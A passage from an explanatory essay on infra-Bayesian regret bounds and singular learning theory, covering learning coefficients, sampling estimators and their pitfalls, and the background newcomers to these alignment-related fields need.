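- Every option must allow at least one such mean. Also, for some constant S between 0 and 1, any solution outside the ball must be at least S times as far from the ball as it is from the nearest allowed mean. This keeps the solutions from almost grazing the ball.

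Let V be the best expected reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The regret over T rounds is TV minus the learner's expected total reward. According to the theorem, there is a learner that has regret at most Õ(√T) for every T and every true hypothesis in the class, and runs in time polynomial in T and the length of the problem's description. Õ hides logarithmic factors and a factor polynomial in the dimensions, 1/S and the range of the reward.

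Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Playing 100 times as many rounds therefore multiplies the bound by 10, so the bound per round falls to a tenth. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the game includes an older bandit problem with that limit.

A simpler learner in the same paper gives an idea of what the proofs involve. It plays one option for a block of n rounds, averages the outcomes to reduce noise, and keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of options and mean outcomes it treats as possible. If the new average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. It then picks the option with the best worst case among the mean outcomes the ellipsoid allows.

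Ignoring constants and logarithms, this learner's regret is at most n + T/√n. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and blocks of n = 10,000, each term is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. The argument uses matrices, volumes and the convergence of averages, which should be familiar to someone who has taken a good undergraduate course in linear algebra and probability.

The theorem applies only within narrow limits. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the game are NP-hard, so researchers don't expect any fast algorithm to solve them.

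More general results exist if computing time doesn't matter. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, proved the first regret bounds for games of this kind. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) built a broader theory that also covers tasks with several steps. One of its examples is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well with ordinary probabilities but can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions, partly because people may react to its earlier actions.

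For multi-step tasks with finitely many states and actions, Appel and Kosoy reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, where T is the number of episodes. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same regret growth. The proofs adapt recent reinforcement learning theory and use a learner modelled on a prediction market, so a reader needs much more background to follow them than to understand the ellipsoid.

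### What better teaching has changed

Diffractor warned in the original introduction that the posts required "loading a tower of novel concepts" and that nobody could get through them in one sitting. Diffractor also offered a group reading and invited people with "the relevant math skills" to join. Two years later, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) acknowledged that readers found the work formidable and provided exercises for people who wanted to learn to develop their own proofs.

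A note later added to the introduction recommends that newcomers start instead with Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, because the original sequence uses obsolete notation and wasn't written with teaching in mind. Gelb's sequence begins with the betting game, followed by a whole post on ordinary reinforcement learning. Credal sets come third and multi-step decisions fourth. Objects more general than credal sets appear only in the fifth part, so a reader can get as far as regret and learnability without meeting them.

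Even so, the third part covers several topologies, and terms still vary between sources. Kosoy used the term "imprecise bandits" in 2024, but a year later they were called "robust bandits". The 2025 paper's "imprecise beliefs" are called "credal sets" in the 2026 paper. Sources that minimise losses instead of maximising rewards tend to use "supra" where others use "infra".

A course that Gergely and Kōshin announced in 2025 gives the clearest estimate of how long infra-Bayesianism takes to learn. It was to run for six weeks at four hours a week, with a lecture, a discussion and about two hours of problems each week. Applicants had to answer entry questions and be as proficient as a university mathematics major, though they didn't need a degree. Gergely and Kōshin wanted "mathematical dexterity (not domain knowledge)" and said that most of the topics didn't depend on advanced branches of mathematics.

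Those 24 hours would cover only the first part of the route from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism. The topics included bandits, Markov decision processes and *sample complexity*, the amount of data a learner needs. The course was many times longer than Fox and Everitt's tutorial on causal diagrams, but it also aimed to get people solving problems.

The theory itself has also become tidier. Diffractor reports that one device, which at first seemed a hack that happened to work, now follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

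That device, the *Nirvana trick*, deals with environments that predict the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the clear box behind. The agent's set contains one environment for each prediction, and an agent that acts against the prediction receives an infinite reward. Taking only the opaque box then yields $1 million if predicted and infinity if not, so its worst case is $1 million. The worst case for taking both boxes is $1,000, so a maximin agent takes only the opaque box.

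Aryal and colleagues, fourteen participants in a research programme and their mentor, built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the corner points of its set, because the lowest value always occurs at one of them. The agent picked the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with unknown probabilities. It was designed to optimise the worst case, so the second result mainly confirms that the method works as intended. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it can't yet do for infra-Bayesianism what PyCID does for influence diagrams.

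### What the extra mathematics buys

A modeller can draw Newcomb's problem as an influence diagram by treating the decision as a choice of policy and drawing an arrow from it to the prediction. The larger difference is that an infra-Bayesian learner can have a guarantee even when its best hypothesis describes only part of the truth, a case the diagrams leave out. But a regret bound doesn't identify which variables the learner has a reason to control.

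Applying the basic rule is about as easy as applying a path test. Choosing a bet on the urn means finding the lowest of a few averages, and the repaired update adds one number to track. Applying the learnability theorem is harder, because the user has to understand its conditions and check that the rewards and hypotheses are linear. The short form of the result also omits constants, so the user can't tell from it how many rounds are enough.

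Modelling is in one respect easier than drawing a diagram, because the designers can supply a whole class of hypotheses and let the learner find out which ones hold. Each hypothesis can also leave unspecified whatever nobody understands. But the designers have to decide how much to leave open. If the gambler allowed any chance of red from 0 to 1, the coin would still guarantee 0.5, but betting on either colour alone would guarantee nothing, and no amount of play could improve on the coin. If the gambler assumed a range of 0.55 to 0.6 and the true chance was 0.45, a bet on red would fall short of its supposed guarantee of 0.55. A range that is too wide, like a diagram with unnecessary arrows, is safe but less informative.

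Proving new results requires the most background, though how much varies a great deal within the field. General results about infinite histories require topology and functional analysis, neither of which is used in proofs about incentive diagrams. The bandit results require less, so a newcomer who knows linear algebra, probability and some complexity theory could probably start with the ellipsoid learner, look for other games it can play efficiently, and learn the topology later.

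## Singular learning theory: what a newcomer must learn

Training a neural network means adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it fits a set of examples. A huge number of parameter settings can make a large network fit the same examples, but the network can behave very differently on new inputs depending on the setting. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed for over twenty years, is the study of which of these settings learning favours.

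The traditional statistical approach is to count a model's parameters. A model with more parameters can fit more patterns, so it needs more data before anyone should trust its predictions. This works badly for neural networks. Levine recounts that large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when researchers replace the correct labels with random ones. A two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to reproduce any labels for n examples with d inputs each, so 2,010 parameters are enough for a thousand examples with ten inputs each. Yet networks far larger than that, trained on real labels, often do well on new examples.

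Counting parameters is misleading because parameters can be redundant. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged because it depends only on the product ab. A model is *regular* if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters changes those predictions to first order. Otherwise it is *singular*, as neural networks are.

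### Free energy

The *loss* measures how badly a setting fits the data. Plotting the loss as height over all possible settings gives a *loss surface*, and training is a search for its low points.

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all the settings instead of picking one low point. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each setting before it sees any data. After n examples, it multiplies each prior probability by e^(−n × loss) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. A region of the surface can therefore hold a large share of the posterior by being low or by being wide.

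The *free energy* of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight before rescaling, so regions with lower free energy get more of the posterior. Watanabe proved that for large n, leaving out smaller terms,

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the loss at the lowest point of the region, and λ is the *learning coefficient*, which describes how much volume there is near that point. The logarithm comes from the volume of settings that keep most of their weight. A setting loses most of its weight once its loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. If the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, the volume that keeps its weight is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so counting parameters gives the right answer there.

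The two terms can favor different solutions. Suppose the solution the designers want has a loss 0.01 lower than a cruder one, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. The cruder solution has the lower free energy while 0.01n is less than 10 log n, or up to about 9,100 examples. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way alignment could fail, where the crude solution is a simplistic and dangerous version of what the designers intended.

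If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the same coefficient also determines a Bayesian learner's average error on new data, which is about λ/n. A solution with a small coefficient is "simple" in this sense, however many parameters it has.

### Three small cases

We can work out λ for a simple loss by measuring the volume of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. Here K is the excess loss, and each parameter ranges from −1 to 1.

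When the excess loss is K = w², it is at most ε for w between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2, the value we would expect from counting one parameter.

When **K = w⁴**, w can be anywhere between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The only perfect setting is still w = 0, but the valley has a flatter floor. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives other examples of two losses with the same perfect settings but different coefficients.

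**K = a²b²** is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the tiny network above when the correct output is always zero. The loss is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the valley floor is a cross. To find the area where K is below ε, let s = √ε and consider the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive. If a is below s, b can take any value, which contributes an area of s. If a is larger, b can go up to s/a, which contributes s log(1/s) in total. The four quarters together have area 4s(1 + log(1/s)). The power of ε is therefore 1/2, with an extra logarithm, whereas counting the two parameters would give a power of 1.

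The table adds an ordinary two-parameter bowl for comparison.

| Excess loss | Size of the region within ε | Size when ε = 0.0001 | λ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 0.02 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 0.22 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a² + b² | πε | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |

The cross has about 700 times as much near-perfect area as the bowl at this ε, and the ratio grows as ε shrinks. The cross's extra logarithm doesn't change λ, but it lowers the free energy by a further log log n.

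In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, gives a rule of thumb for finding the coefficient λ without integrals. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. For example, a model with ten parameters whose loss uses only eight squares has two free directions and a λ of 4.

### What the general theorem needs

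The three cases are easy because each loss is already a product of powers, so λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent. The loss of a real network almost never has this form, so the general proof has to rewrite it that way first.

Even the bowl a² + b² isn't a product, but a change of coordinates turns it into one. Put a = u and b = uv. Then K = u²(1 + v²), and the factor in brackets never comes near zero, so only u² matters. The new coordinates also distort area, because a small patch at (u, v) corresponds to a patch |u| times as large on the original map. When K contains u^k and the distortion contains u^h, that factor contributes (h + 1)/k, and λ is the smallest such contribution. Here this gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, in agreement with the table. (Swapping a and b covers the part of the map that these coordinates miss.)

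*Resolution of singularities* is the theorem that some change of coordinates will do this for any *analytic* loss, meaning one that a power series describes near each point. Heisuke Hironaka proved it in 1964. Finding suitable coordinates can be very hard. Even the loss (a² − b³)² takes three successive changes of coordinates, which give λ = 5/12.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, call explicit resolution generally impractical. They present what they believe is the first algorithm that finds the exact learning coefficient for any polynomial loss with only two parameters. They also find that adding layers lowers the coefficient in some small networks that reuse the same weights.

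The proof also needs limit theorems for random functions. The toy losses are averages over all possible data, but a learner sees only n examples, so its loss surface differs randomly from the average one. The ordinary central limit theorem describes this difference near the single best setting of a regular model. In a singular model, the best settings can form a curve or surface, and the proof has to control the difference everywhere along it at once. Watanabe does this in the new coordinates, where the difference approaches a random function with a known kind of distribution.

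Levine states the theorem for models that can represent the truth exactly, the assumption infra-Bayesianism was built to avoid. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker condition, which limits how much the loss varies between examples.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

A newcomer can skip all of this and still measure something. The *local learning coefficient* is λ for the neighbourhood of one particular setting, such as the one that training reached. Lau and colleagues estimate it like this:

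1. Start from the trained parameters and record the loss.
2. Take a small step towards lower loss on a random batch of examples, add some random noise, and pull the parameters slightly back towards the starting point.
3. Repeat this many times and average the loss along the way.
4. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by n/log n.

If moving around nearby barely raises the loss, many nearby weights do almost as well, and the estimate is low. With 10,000 examples, n/log n is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54. The steps and noise are balanced so that the procedure should recover λ. On the toy losses, it would give 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

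The sampler is ordinary training with added noise and a pull toward the trained weights, so standard machine learning software can run it. Lau and colleagues provide pseudocode and a guide to choosing the settings. Someone who can train a network could probably get a first estimate in an afternoon without knowing Hironaka's theorem.

The method was checked on *deep linear networks*, which have many layers but can only multiply their inputs by matrices. Miki Aoyagi had already worked out the exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates matched them in networks with up to 100 million parameters. The method was also tested on ResNet18, an image classifier whose exact coefficients are unknown, so those estimates were only compared with one another. Larger training steps and smaller batches went with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

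### A test on a language model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the estimates identify the parts of a network that matter. They gave Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, strings of nested brackets and had it predict each closing bracket. The trained model's top prediction was right about 60% of the time.

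For each of the model's 144 components, the researchers estimated the local learning coefficient while varying only that component's parameters. They also set each component's output to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the theory is a good guide, the change should be larger for components with more tightly constrained parameters.

The two rankings of the components agreed to a fair extent, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The main experiment covered only one model and one artificial task, so even the higher correlation may not hold for other networks.

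When Ji and colleagues kept the sampled parameters close enough to preserve the model's predictions, ordinary curvature explained nearly the whole estimate, and everything else typically contributed about 0.03%. Curvature is a much older measure of which parameters matter, so a practitioner could have learned almost as much about these components without singular learning theory. The estimate also kept growing as they gave the data more weight, when it should have settled at λ. This doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorem, which describes a limit that the experiment may not have come close to.

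### How the estimate goes wrong

The sampler can move too far from the trained weights. Ji and colleagues found that, with standard settings, it moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The result then describes a different part of the loss surface. A pull back toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this outweighed the effect of the data, so they had to use other sampling methods for their main measurements.

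The sampler can also move from the solution under study to a neighbouring one with lower loss. This happened in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) because the step size was badly chosen. Smaller steps help, but the sampler then needs more of them.

The sampling run may be too short for the loss to level off. In additional runs with the usual sampler, Ji and colleagues saw the loss still rising during the recorded stretch about 90% of the time. Averaging only that stretch, instead of the whole run, nearly doubled the typical estimate but hardly changed the order of the components. This is a good reason to compare estimates with each other and not to read much into a single one.

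No single group of sampler settings works everywhere. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists five experiments with step sizes from 0.003 down to 0.00001, because the sampler had to be tuned to stay numerically stable. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that the sampler has no theoretical guarantee of converging, and that tuning it is demanding when nobody knows the true answer.

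A beginner can easily miss these failures, because the program prints a plausible number either way. A path test on a diagram is at least correct for that diagram.

### Is training Bayesian?

The most serious objection to using the theory for alignment is that its theorems describe a Bayesian learner, while engineers train networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges the parameters towards lower loss on small batches of data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that this process doesn't necessarily find the parameters the posterior favours. Murfet told AXRP that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to stochastic gradient descent.

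They reply that the theory has still been a useful guide in experiments. Murfet cites a study of language models with about three million parameters. The theory had led researchers to look for distinct stages in training, and they found four or five, most of which were hard to see in the loss alone. He added that it was still unclear whether the same is true of very large models. Levine mentions a more theoretical link, a derivation of gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. These are good reasons to keep testing the connection, but they don't establish it.

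Even if training did favour low coefficients, the favoured solution might not be the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when they moved the coin. The theory doesn't guarantee that "reach the coin" has a lower coefficient than "move right".

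Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat this as a reason to study the subject. Developers mostly try to align AI systems by choosing their training data, so they need to know which solutions the data will favour. Some critics think this understanding is unnecessary. The researchers reply that people shouldn't expect to handle a powerful and dangerous technology safely with only a shallow, empirical grasp of it. They tell those who think it is out of reach that being difficult doesn't make it unnecessary.

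This is a strong case for understanding how networks generalise, but a weaker one for studying the learning coefficient in particular. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* still lists as an open question whether local learning coefficients measured during training can predict changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. A positive answer would improve the theory's standing in alignment more than another theorem about the posterior would.

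### What the field asks of newcomers

Levine recommends ARENA, a general curriculum, for the engineering side, and the Iliad Intensive for the theory. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long, full-time course for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Lau and colleagues divide their paper similarly, relying on volumes and pictures in the main text and putting the formal theory in the appendices.

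Many mathematicians want to contribute to AI safety but lack a clear entry point, according to Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, a six-week programme in late 2025. Its talks included an introduction to the links between algebraic geometry and learning. Another speaker described the samplers' success on very large networks as poorly understood and in several respects surprising, so both the theory and parts of the practical method are unfinished.

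Levine offers a small problem to start with. A network with nine hidden neurons learns to add whole numbers modulo 5, as on a clock with five hours. In some exact solutions, each neuron uses simple waves of a single frequency. The problem is to determine whether, near such a solution, every exact solution with the lowest local coefficient has this form. If so, the simplest solutions by the theory's measure would also be ones people can interpret.

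### What it adds to the diagrams, and at what price

When a fair grade predictor and a discriminatory one tie for best, an incentive diagram doesn't show which of them training will reach. Singular learning theory addresses this question with the local learning coefficient, which, as *Patterning* (2026) explains, determines which of several solutions with equal loss the posterior favours. Someone could train both predictors and compare their estimated coefficients, but the answer would depend on the network and would predict the result of training only if training resembles Bayesian learning. The coefficient alone would not show what either predictor has an incentive to control.

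The theory is easy to apply when the loss is already a product of powers, because λ can be read off the exponents. For a real network, λ has to be estimated with a sampler, which takes programming experience and enough judgement to recognise a bad run. Learning to do this is harder than learning to check paths in a graph, but much easier than learning the mathematics behind the theory.

Modelling takes less invention than drawing a causal diagram, because the network, the loss and the data already exist. The user still has to choose which parameters to vary, how far to let them move and which data to use, and these choices affect the results. For example, the choice of data probably accounts for much of the drop from 0.64 to 0.16 in the bracket experiment.

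A newcomer must learn the most to prove results. Proving a general result may require algebraic geometry and the theory of random functions, neither of which appears in the proofs about incentives. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even finding the exact coefficient for a single family of models usually requires its own mathematical analysis. Small cases like Levine's are easier to start with, because a student can work on them using symmetry arguments and computer algebra before learning the general theory.
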